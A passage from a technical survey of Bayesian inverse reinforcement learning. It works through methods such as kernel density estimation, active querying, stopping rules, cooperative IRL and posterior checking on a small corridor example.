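*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning by using demonstrations from earlier tasks whose rewards are known. It estimates how probable an action is under a new reward from similar states and actions in those tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar rewards. This is kernel density estimation, in which a kernel determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

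Suppose the robot has seen many people with θ1 and θ2 in the corridor and wants the action probabilities for θ3 at the first step. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, θ1 gets a weight of 0.27 and θ2 gets 0.73. The estimated probabilities of going left, staying and going right are 0.245, 0.245 and 0.510, while the Boltzmann model gives 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The estimate for going left is right only by coincidence. The other two are wrong because averaging the action probabilities of two kinds of people does not give those of a person who wants both ends.

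Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour as both sets of data grow, if the earlier tasks cover the space of rewards well enough. Their experiments used two to four earlier rewards. On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the posterior mean put the highest reward in the correct corner but was wrong in some other states. On a 10-by-10 grid, they reduced the unknowns to two feature weights and recovered the weights' signs and relative sizes. In a simulated sepsis task, they compressed the 46 measurements to three features. With fewer than 1,000 observations of the new task, the rewards they inferred led to better policies than AVRIL's.

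The method doesn't need a Bellman equation, so the only change a deadline requires is adding the number of steps left to the state. But it multiplies the estimated probabilities of state-action pairs as if the pairs were independent. In the corridor, someone who goes right from B is always at C next, so the product counts that move twice, once as an action and again through the state it leads to. This can make the posterior too narrow, so the narrow posteriors that Mandyam and colleagues report are not in themselves evidence of accuracy.

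If no earlier tasks are available and each planning run is slow, Bayesian optimisation can reduce the number of runs. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues) fits a Gaussian process to the log-likelihood as a function of the reward's parameters. After each planning run, the program tries the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far.

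An ordinary kernel works badly because rewards with very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead describe each reward by how probable it makes the demonstration compared with random trajectories from the same start. Rewards that give all these trajectories the same relative probabilities then count as one point. In a task with a deadline, potential shaping can change how attractive the final state is, and in that case the description separates the shaped reward from the original. The method finds several rewards that explain the demonstrations well and estimates the likelihood for rewards between them. To get a posterior, the robot would still have to multiply that estimate by a prior and normalise the result, which is practical only when the reward has few parameters.

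### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | A short list of rewards | One planning run per candidate | 807 possible words in the block-spelling task |
| PolicyWalk | Known transitions and a finite list of states | 246.43 seconds per effective sample at 144 states | Random tasks with 1,000 states |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | As above, with continuous rewards | 18.44 seconds per effective sample at 144 states | A 144-state grid |
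| ValueWalk | One free reward for each Q-value in the exact version | 0.77 seconds per effective sample at 144 states, and 2 to 19 hours for control tasks | Lunar Lander, with 8 measurements per state |
| AVRIL | Independent normal rewards, one set of Q-values and a hand-chosen λ | 1 to 5 minutes for control tasks | Atari games from pixels, with a poor score in Pong |
| QVIRL | Jointly normal Q-values | About 20,000 training steps | Atari games from pixels |
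| Kernel density | Demonstrations from tasks with known rewards | No planning, but a comparison with every earlier example | A sepsis simulator with 46 measurements, compressed to 3 features |
| Bayesian optimisation | A reward with a few parameters | One planning run per reward tried | A simulated robot arm reaching for a target |

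## Updating, asking and acting during a task

A robot that watches a task in progress receives its evidence one action at a time. It can update the posterior after each action:

p(r | a_1, …, a_t) ∝ p(r | a_1, …, a_{t−1}) × π_t(a_t | s_t, r)

The posterior after one action becomes the prior for the next. As long as the reward stays the same, the robot ends with the posterior it would have computed from the whole demonstration at once. Each update takes little computation, because the robot can plan for every candidate reward function before the task starts and then look up one probability per candidate after each action.

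Suppose the person in the corridor goes left from B and then stays at A until time runs out. With equal priors, Boltzmann choice and β = 1, the posterior changes as follows:

| Observation | Likelihood under θ1, θ2, θ3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Left from B, 3 steps left | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |
| Stay at A, 2 steps left | 0.422, 0.333, 0.422 | 0.678, 0.072, 0.249 |
| Stay at A, 1 step left | 0.422, 0.333, 0.422 | 0.689, 0.058, 0.253 |

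The first action provides nearly all the evidence about the reward. D is three moves from A, so the person can't reach it with two steps left, and someone with θ3 has the same Q-values as someone with θ1. Staying at A therefore doesn't change the odds between them. It is weak evidence against θ2, because someone with θ2 has nothing left to gain and picks actions at random, which keeps them at A two times in three.

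The robot has to keep track of the steps left. If it used the Q-values for three steps when only two remained, it would calculate as if someone with θ2 still had a reason to head back, and the second observation would lower the probability of θ2 to 0.047 instead of 0.072.

A robot that holds samples from the posterior can update them by multiplying each sample's weight by the likelihood of each new action under that sample. After several informative actions, a few samples may carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how evenly the weight is spread. Ten samples with equal weights count as ten, but if one has weight 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, they count as only 1.2. When the effective sample size falls this low, the robot needs to draw new samples.

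### When the person changes their mind

If the person's goal may change, old actions should count for less. A simple model says that before each new observation there is a probability q that the person has drawn a new goal from the prior p_0. The robot first computes

p_new(r) = (1 − q) p(r) + q p_0(r)

and then multiplies by the likelihood as usual. This assumes that the person doesn't foresee the change, since the Q-values treat the current goal as permanent.

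Suppose the person starts the corridor task twelve times, going left from B the first ten times and right the last two. A robot that assumes a fixed reward still gives θ1 a probability above 0.99. A robot that allows a 10% chance of a new goal before each task gives θ1 only 0.14 and now favours θ3, at 0.48. This second robot can never become certain, however. Its probability for θ1 levels off at about 0.974 no matter how often the person goes left.

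### People who plan a little at a time

These updates still assume that the person knows the value of every action and makes mistakes only when choosing. People often plan part of the way, act, and then discover a mistake. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches for a plan until a random search budget runs out, follows the partial plan, and searches again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

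Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of "particles", each consisting of a possible goal and a possible partial plan. For each new observation, it does the following:

1. Extend any plan that has run out, using the same limited search as the modelled person.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample, which copies the probable particles and drops the improbable ones.
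4. Propose changes to some of the survivors, either a new goal that is close to the person's current position or a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong.

Without the last step, a robot that has dropped a goal could never recover it. The algorithm also avoids planning for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with two Boltzmann baselines that approximate the Q-values by sampling states. One samples from the whole task. The other samples the states on the person's complete path, which a robot could not know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through, with the average seconds per step in brackets.

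| Task | Particles | Boltzmann, ordinary sampling | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67% (2.55) | 92% (0.16) | 86% (0.12) |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74% (0.86) | 33% (154) | 80% (7.01) |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 91% (4.15) | 56% (63.6) | 96% (2.12) |
| Computer intrusion, 20 goals | 87% (28.0) | 5% (1,069) | 100% (6.00) |

The particle method's main advantage is computational. Ordinary sampling was slow and inaccurate in the three larger tasks. However, the Boltzmann model with the path known in advance ranked the true goal first more often than the particle method did in all four tasks, although the particle method gave the true goal a higher probability in three of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths from their own model of the person, which favours their method. On paths from five real people, the particle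 method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the spelling task.

A small study of human judgments supports the model more directly. Eight people watched ten paths, six of which involved detours or failure, and inferred the goal as each path unfolded. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the particle method and 0.51 with the Boltzmann baseline. When someone turned back to fetch a second key, the viewers quickly changed their minds about the goal. The Boltzmann model revised its estimate more slowly because it treated the retreat as a likely slip.

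### Choosing what to ask

Watching more of the same behaviour may teach the robot little, so it can ask the person to demonstrate from a different state. For example, with one step left at C, someone with θ1 cannot reach a reward and goes right with probability 0.333, while someone with θ3 can reach one by stepping into D and goes right with probability 0.787. Seeing even one action at C therefore helps the robot tell θ1 from θ3, which it could never do by watching the person at A.

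The robot can choose what to ask by expected information gain, which is the entropy of the current posterior minus the average entropy after the answer, weighting each possible answer by its current probability. It can instead ask about situations where its own plan might do badly. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses value at risk, a cautious estimate of regret. Regret is the reward lost by following the robot's plan instead of the best one. The 95% value at risk is the smallest value for which the regret is at or below that value with at least 95% posterior probability.

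The two rules can disagree. Suppose the posterior is 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the robot's plan is the best one for θ1.

| Starting cell | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information from one action, 1 step left (bits) | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.114 | 0.063 |
| Expected information from one action, 3 steps left (bits) | 0.053 | 0.280 | 0.458 | 0.184 |
| 95% value at risk of the plan, 3 steps left | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

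A robot that chooses its question to gain information asks about C with three steps left. If it instead asks where its plan is risky, it asks about D, because it plans to walk away from D and would lose 5 if the reward is θ3. But an action from D is less informative, partly because two of the three actions there have the same effect. The table also shows that, in a task with a deadline, a question needs to specify the number of steps left as well as the state.

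In Brown and colleagues' method, the learner samples rewards from the posterior, computes the regret under each sample of the plan for the most probable reward, and asks about the state with the highest value at risk. In tests on 8-by-8 grids, this reduced regret faster than asking random questions or asking about the states where the person's action was hardest to predict. On a grid with few informative states, random questioning took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

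The robot can also show a trajectory and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts, which can be easier than giving a demonstration. The robot learned more from each of these questions when it chose them with an earlier method based on information gain, but choosing one took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds using value at risk.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines the two ideas by seeking information about regret. For each state and alternative action, the robot classifies its planned action as correct, nearly correct or wrong, then asks the question whose answer should reveal most about these labels. It therefore ignores reward details that don't affect what it should do.

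The paper gives an example of how earlier rules waste questions. In one state, the robot knows which action is best but not whether it is worth 5 or 7. In another, it doesn't know which of two actions is best. A rule that measures uncertainty about the person's action probabilities scores the first state at 1.0 and the second at 0.86, so the robot asks about the first, where the answer can't change its plan. A second rule prefers states where the next action is hard to predict. With this rule, the robot can get stuck asking about a "jail" state in which all actions are equally good and the person always chooses at random.

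The paper's minimum information gain for discounted problems also gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions the robot needs before its policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it loses less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The labels have at most log 3 × S × A × (A − 1) of entropy, and dividing this by the minimum gain gives the bound. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, the bound is about a trillion questions, which is too loose to be a useful estimate of how many a person would have to answer.

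The experiments needed far fewer. On 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to states the robot expects to visit reached zero regret by question 50 and met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1. In the jail example, the new methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. But the value-at-risk rule did about as well on 8-by-8 grids where the robot could start anywhere.

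To adapt the guarantee to a deadline of H steps, we can replace the discounted threshold (1 − γ)ε with ε/H. A policy's total regret is the sum of its losses at each step, so if it loses at most ε/H per step, it loses at most ε overall. The proof would also have to count each combination of state and steps left separately.

Choosing useful questions also depends on having an accurate posterior. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL, the variational method that keeps a distribution over Q-values, with up to 30 questions on small grids. It learned almost as well as the ValueWalk sampler, while AVRIL, which keeps only one set of Q-values, stopped improving after about ten questions. In the spacecraft-landing task, QVIRL did much better with chosen questions than with random ones.

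### Knowing when to stop

The robot can also use value at risk to decide when it has seen enough. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the regret of the robot's policy under each of N sampled rewards and sort the results. The 95th percentile of the samples is only an estimate, so they choose a higher value from the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest regret is an upper bound on the true 95% value at risk with about 95% confidence. This assumes independent samples, so using the effective number of samples is safer when they come from a random walk.

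Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this bound into a stopping rule. They divide the regret by the difference in value between the best policy and a random one, so 0 means the policy is perfect and 1 means it is no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the bound falls below a threshold the person chose.

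In the corridor, suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the person keeps starting at B with three steps remaining and moving left. The robot plans to go to A and stay. If the true reward is θ3, this plan earns 3 instead of 4, while random moves earn 1.52, so the normalised regret is 1 / (4 − 1.52) = 0.40. The robot can't stop until θ1 has a probability of at least 0.95, which happens after the third step to the left. With a threshold of 0.5, it could stop after the second.

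Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments. They scored its stopping decisions with F1, which is 1 if the robot always stops once its policy is good enough and never earlier. In the two environments with discrete states, the score was near 1 at every threshold. A rule that checked the policy against held-out demonstrations needed at least a quarter more data. A rule that stopped once the policy no longer changed needed fewer demonstrations but was wrong more often, because a policy can stay the same when new demonstrations repeat old ones. Letting the robot choose the states for new demonstrations reduced the number needed by a further 13%.

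In a study with 11 people and a threshold of 0.3, the Bayesian rule needed demonstrations in 22% of states in a grid task, compared with 45% and 64% for the other two rules. People rated its policies 4.31 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.47 and 4.00, but these differences were not statistically significant. Simulations with deliberately bad demonstrations suggest that the rule tolerates some error. It stopped too early less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

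### Acting on the average reward

If the robot takes over and will learn nothing more about the reward, it only needs to plan for the posterior mean reward to earn the highest expected total. Ramachandran and Amir showed this for discounted problems, and it also holds over a finite horizon.

To prove this, let d_t(s, a) be the probability that a policy puts the robot in state s at step t and has it take action a there. The policy's expected total under reward r is

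Σ_t Σ_{s,a} d_t(s, a) r(s, a)

The probabilities d_t depend on the policy and the environment, not on r. When we average the total over the posterior, we can therefore move the average inside the sum, where it replaces r(s, a) with its posterior mean. Every policy has the same expected total under the posterior as under the mean reward, so the robot can find the best policy with a single run of backward induction using the mean reward.

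With the posterior 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, the mean reward is 0.91 for A, 0.58 for D and zero for B and C. From B with three steps left, the total is 2.73 for going to A and 1.16 for going to D, the same as in the earlier comparison of priors. The mean reward leads to the right choice, although it doesn't describe well what any particular person wants, since no candidate has these values.

The argument fails if the robot can learn during the task and change what it does. The person's behaviour depends on the true reward and the robot responds to that behaviour, so how often the robot visits a state also depends on the true reward. The candidate reward functions must also be on a common scale, since one with larger values has more influence on the mean.

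### Guarding against the worst cases

Someone may prefer a robot that does reasonably well under almost every plausible reward to one that does best on average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common way to measure this robustness. At the 10% level, CVaR is the policy's average return over the 10% of posterior probability where it does worst.

In the corridor, going to A earns nothing under θ2. Since θ2 makes up most of the worst 10% for that policy, its CVaR is 0.30. Going to D earns nothing under θ1 and has a CVaR of zero. The robot can raise its CVaR to 1.2 by choosing at random, going to D with probability 0.6 and to A otherwise. Its expected total is then 1.2 under both θ1 and θ2 and 3.6 under θ3. But its average over the whole posterior is 1.79, down from 2.73 for always going to A. No single reward function can replace the posterior, because the reward functions that make up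 the worst 10% depend on the policy.

Bajgar and colleagues compared both kinds of policy on the 100 random grids they used to test QVIRL. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. For the last two columns, they used the ValueWalk posterior, under which a policy can score above 100.

| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Average in the worst 10% |
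|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

Caution brought little benefit for the two better posteriors. It improved the worst 10% by about 2 points for ValueWalk and 1 for QVIRL, both within the standard errors, and it lowered QVIRL's average return by 17 points. The worst cases lie in the tail of the posterior, where an approximate method is least reliable. Caution helped AVRIL much more, but even AVRIL's cautious policy did far worse than QVIRL's ordinary one.

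### When a question is worth the time

Asking a question takes time that the robot could spend on the task. Suppose the robot must choose A or D for the person and keep them there for the remaining n steps. With the posterior above, A is worth 0.91 per step. If the robot knew the reward, it would choose A under θ1 and D under θ2 and θ3, which is worth 0.665 × 1 + 0.090 × 1 + 0.245 × 2 = 1.245 per step on average. Knowing the reward therefore adds 0.335 per step, or 0.335n in total.

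The value of an answer shrinks as the deadline approaches. If a question takes one step, during which the person earns nothing, then with n steps remaining, asking is worth 1.245(n − 1) and not asking is worth 0.91n. The robot should therefore ask only if at least four steps remain.

A demonstration would improve this choice less than a complete answer would. Seeing one action from C with three steps left would add 0.212 per step, because a move to the right would lead the robot to pick D. Seeing an action from D would add only 0.023. The value-at-risk rule ranked a demonstration from D higher because it scores how the robot would do if it started at D, which is a different problem from this choice. A robot that knows what decision it faces can compare questions by how much they would improve that decision.

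In most tasks, the robot must decide at every step whether to act, ask or wait for the person to reveal more. This makes the problem a partially observed MDP (POMDP), where the reward is the hidden part of the state and the person's actions are the observations. The robot's policy depends on its current posterior as well as the visible state. With three possible human actions per step, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after 20 steps.

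*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. It also concludes that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, a robot probably could not act optimally using only polynomial time and memory during the task. These results cover POMDPs in general. An unknown reward that never changes is a special kind of hidden state, so the results don't by themselves show that every problem with such a reward is this hard.

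A common shortcut is to assume that all uncertainty about the reward will disappear after the next step. The robot then needs only the Q-values for each candidate reward function, averaged over the posterior. But under this assumption it has no reason to ask a question that reduces its reward, because it expects to learn the reward function without asking.

### When the person teaches on purpose

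So far, the person has acted as if the robot weren't there. Someone who knows that the robot is learning may choose a more revealing action, even if it earns less reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward, although only the person knows what it is. Both benefit when the robot understands the reward, so neither needs a separate incentive to teach or learn.

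In one example, a person chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ = 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, which are worth 1.02. If the robot takes this as a preference for staples, it makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in their own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In general, making one of each leads to a total of 51 and making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone working alone would do so only at θ = 1/2.

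Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a grid task with a fixed horizon. The person controlled the robot for the first half, and the robot acted alone in the second. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's policy had significantly lower regret after the teacher's demonstration than after the expert's, although the robot still interpreted the teacher's demonstration as ordinary expert behaviour.

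### What teaching does to the likelihood

If the robot knows that the person may be teaching, it should use a different likelihood. The person's Q-values now account for how the robot will respond, which depends on the robot's current posterior. The same action, in the same state with the same number of steps left, can therefore support different conclusions about the reward when the posterior is different.

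*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) builds such a likelihood in four stages. It starts with a person who acts alone, then models a robot that learns from that person, a person who anticipates this robot's response, and finally a robot that expects the person to anticipate its response.

In the corridor, the person takes one step from B with three steps left, and the robot then keeps them at A or D for the remaining two. A robot that uses the ordinary likelihood and equal priors picks A after a step to the left and D after anything else. A person with θ1 who knows this gets 3 by going left and 0 otherwise. With θ2 they get 0 and 2, and with θ3 they get 3 and 4.

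With β = 1, the probabilities of stepping left become 0.909, 0.063 and 0.155. After a step left, the posterior is 0.806, 0.056 and 0.138, compared with 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 under the ordinary likelihood. The final robot still picks A after a step left and D otherwise, so the person has no reason to change their behaviour again.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show why this can matter even when the person never errs. Suppose an action is optimal under both the true goal and a wrong one, the true goal has k optimal actions, and the wrong one has m. If b is the prior probability of the true goal, a robot that uses the ordinary likelihood can't raise it above

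m b / (m b + k (1 − b))

after seeing that action. In their block-building example, k = 1 and m = 2, so if b is below one third, the posterior stays below one half. The robot then builds the wrong structure whatever the person does. A robot that expects teaching can treat the same action as a deliberate signal for the true goal.

However, the person may not be teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) finds that a robot that wrongly expects teaching does worse than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour. In its experiments, the ordinary likelihood was the better choice whether or not the person was teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that expecting teaching makes the robot more responsive to the person's actions and so gives the person more control. There is little evidence on how people behave. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman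 Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found some signs of teaching in people working with a robot, but describe their study as very preliminary.

### Solving the cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP for a single planner who chooses rules for both players. A rule for the person specifies an action for every possible reward, so with 3 actions and 20 candidate rewards there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules at each step. The reduced problem is therefore impractical to solve for all but tiny games.

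Malik and colleagues remove this factor. The person knows the reward, so once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each action, it can compute the person's Q-values and best action for each reward without searching through rules. The same calculation works for a Boltzmann-rational person. In a cooking task with two ingredients and three possible recipes, exact planning took 395 seconds with the original method and 0.11 seconds with the new one. With four recipes, the original method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

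In a version with three ingredients, the solution has the person subtly teach the robot which meal they want. Someone who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, while someone who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn, because any useful ingredient might suggest soup. The person and robot always made the right meal this way, whereas a robot using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time. When simulated people didn't teach and acted as if they were alone, the pair made the right meal only about 70% of the time if the people were fully rational, and 40% if they made mistakes.

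Recent methods handle larger problems by giving up some generality or exactness. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Working with a simulated person, the assistant completed 27% of each structure on average and was more effective than one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the full game exactly, but only for tasks in which one well-chosen human action can reveal the goal.

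*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person takes one action and the assistant responds. The person's preferences may change between rounds but can't depend on what happened earlier. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. No state carries over between rounds in these games. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas a robot learning from demonstrations never sees it.

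## Checking the posterior and finding its errors

A robot's posterior can be wrong because the program failed to compute what the assumptions imply, or because the assumptions are false. Checking the computation first makes sense because a programming error can look like odd behaviour by the person.

### Has the sampler converged?

A random walk that stops too soon reports only the rewards near its starting point. To detect this, the designer can run several walks, called chains, from widely separated starting points and see whether they agree. The usual measure is the potential scale reduction factor, R̂. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains,

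R̂ = √(1 + V/W)

If the chains agree, R̂ is close to 1. Two chains with averages of 0 and 2, each with variance 1, give V = 2 and R̂ = 1.73, which means they are exploring different rewards. At R̂ = 1.01, V is 2% of W.

Bajgar and colleagues drew 1,000 ValueWalk samples on their 3-by-3 grid after 100 warm-up steps, and R̂ was at most 1.01 for all nine rewards. They drew a million samples from PolicyWalk because its successive samples are much more alike. They compared the two samplers one cell at a time with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and every p-value was above 0.2. Testing each cell separately can't show whether the samplers agree about correlations between cells, so running the same test on the differences between cells is also worthwhile.

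R̂ also can't reveal a peak that no chain has found. Drawing the starting points from the prior makes it less likely that every chain will miss a peak. Variational methods have no chains to compare, so the designer has to test them against a sampler on a small task, or against simulated people.

### Recovering known rewards from simulated people

To check the posterior, the designer draws a reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations by a person who has that reward, and runs the inference on them. Over many repetitions, the posterior's probabilities should match how often each reward is the true one.

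Suppose we simulate 1,000 Boltzmann-rational people for each of the three corridor rewards, with β = 1, and each person takes one step from B with three steps remaining. About 665 people with θ1 go left, along with 90 with θ2 and 245 with θ3. Of these 1,000 people, 66.5% have θ1, which matches the probability the robot assigns to θ1 after seeing one step to the left. If a program reported 90% instead, it would have an error.

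With continuous rewards, the designer can count how often the posterior's 90% intervals contain the true reward. AVRIL failed this test, and QVIRL passed it. The intervals should also be narrower than the prior's.

If the simulated people follow the assumed model, this test checks only the computation. The designer can also simulate people who don't follow the model, to find out how much the model matters. For example, if the 3,000 people look only one step ahead, 576 of those with θ1 go left from B, as do 333 of those with θ2 and 576 of those with θ3. Only 39% of the steps to the left then come from people with θ1, but the robot still gives θ1 a probability of 66.5%.

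### Predicting actions the robot has not seen

A real person's reward is unknown, but the designer can hold back some of the person's actions and test how well the posterior predicts them. The score is the average log probability of the held-back actions. A score below −log A, where A is the number of available actions, is worse than guessing uniformly. A score that falls as the robot sees more demonstrations is also a bad sign.

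Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 held-out trajectories for each of three control tasks. With more demonstrations, ValueWalk's score rose and its predictions became more certain. AVRIL's predictions tended to become less certain, and its score rose consistently only in the spacecraft-landing task. Its score in that task started at about −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the expert's action, one of four available actions.

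In a task with a deadline, the designer should compute the score separately for each number of steps left. Suppose the person has θ3 and looks one step ahead, while the robot is convinced that they have θ1 and plan to the end. These are the probabilities of going left, staying and going right from B:

| Steps left | Robot's prediction | Person's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |
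| 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |
| 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |

The errors disappear on the last step, when there is no future to plan for, which suggests that the robot's model of how the person plans is wrong. Errors that grow towards the deadline may instead mean that the person cares where they finish.

The average score shows little of this error. With three steps left, the robot scores −1.04, compared with −0.98 for a perfect prediction and −1.10 for a uniform guess. Counting actions shows the error more clearly. In 50 such choices, the robot expects 4.5 steps to the right, but the person takes about 10.6, roughly three standard deviations more. Testing from a new cell is more revealing still. At C with three steps left, the robot predicts a step to the right with probability 0.090, but the person takes it 79% of the time.

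### Changing the prior, β and the horizon

The designer can then rerun the inference with other reasonable assumptions. This table shows the posterior over θ1, θ2 and θ3 after the person goes left from B five times with three steps remaining.

| Assumptions | Posterior |
|---|---|
| Equal priors, β = 1, three steps in view | 0.993, 0.000, 0.007 |
| Prior of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.949, 0.000, 0.051 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.786, 0.039, 0.175 |
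| Two steps in view | 0.904, 0.003, 0.093 |
| One step in view | 0.484, 0.031, 0.484 |

Small changes in the probabilities are normal, but a change in what the robot would do is a warning sign. If the robot took over at B with three steps left, it would go to A under every row. If it took over at C, it would go to A under the first four rows but to D under the last. Before acting from C, the robot therefore needs to know how far ahead the person plans.

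### Why more data can make the robot sure of the wrong reward

The width of a posterior measures uncertainty about the reward assuming the model of the person is correct, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. In the earlier example of a misjudged horizon, the person looks one step ahead but the robot assumes they look three steps ahead, so it treats every step to the left as a decision to pass up D.

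| Steps left from B | Posterior if the robot assumes three steps in view | Posterior if it assumes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.388, 0.224, 0.388 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.000, 0.007 | 0.484, 0.031, 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.99995, 0.00000, 0.00005 | 0.499, 0.002, 0.499 |

A real short-sighted person would also stay or go right sometimes, but the robot would still reach the wrong conclusion, only more slowly. Let K(r) be the KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the model's prediction for reward r. On average, each observation adds K(r′) − K(r) to the log odds of r against r′. With unlimited data, the posterior therefore settles on the reward with the smallest K, whether or not it is the true one. For a short-sighted person whose true reward is θ3, K is 0.07 for θ1, 0.80 for θ2 and 0.43 for θ3, so each observation typically multiplies the odds of θ1 against θ3 by 1.44.

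A stopping rule that relies on the posterior fails too. Under the value-at-risk rule described earlier, with a threshold of 0.3, the robot stops asking for demonstrations after three steps to the left. Its plan then has a true normalised regret of 0.40. If the robot takes over at C with three steps remaining, it walks to A and earns 2 under θ3, whereas going to D would earn 6.

People seem to avoid this mistake when they judge others. In an experiment from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), 18 people watched a character try to reach one of three gems behind locked doors. In one of the 16 animations, the character used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, so it got stuck at the second door. Viewers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that moment, a Boltzmann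 model lowered the red gem's probability and favoured the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key.

A model with limited planning and occasional slips correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 across all the animations. It did slightly worse than the simpler models when the only mistakes were slips. The experiment shows how people interpret such mistakes, but because the researchers designed the animations, it can't show how often people make them.

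### Inferring preferences together with biases

The robot can treat the person's biases as further unknowns. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers what someone values together with their beliefs, how noisy their choices are and how they discount the future. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Someone who discounts this way can plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it is close. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

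In the corridor, a naive person with θ3 and three steps left at B prefers to go right only if 1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) > 1, which holds when k is below 0.71. Someone who discounts more steeply goes left, even though they like D twice as much as A.

In Evans and colleagues' main example, a person chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, and on the café trip takes a detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. Their model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

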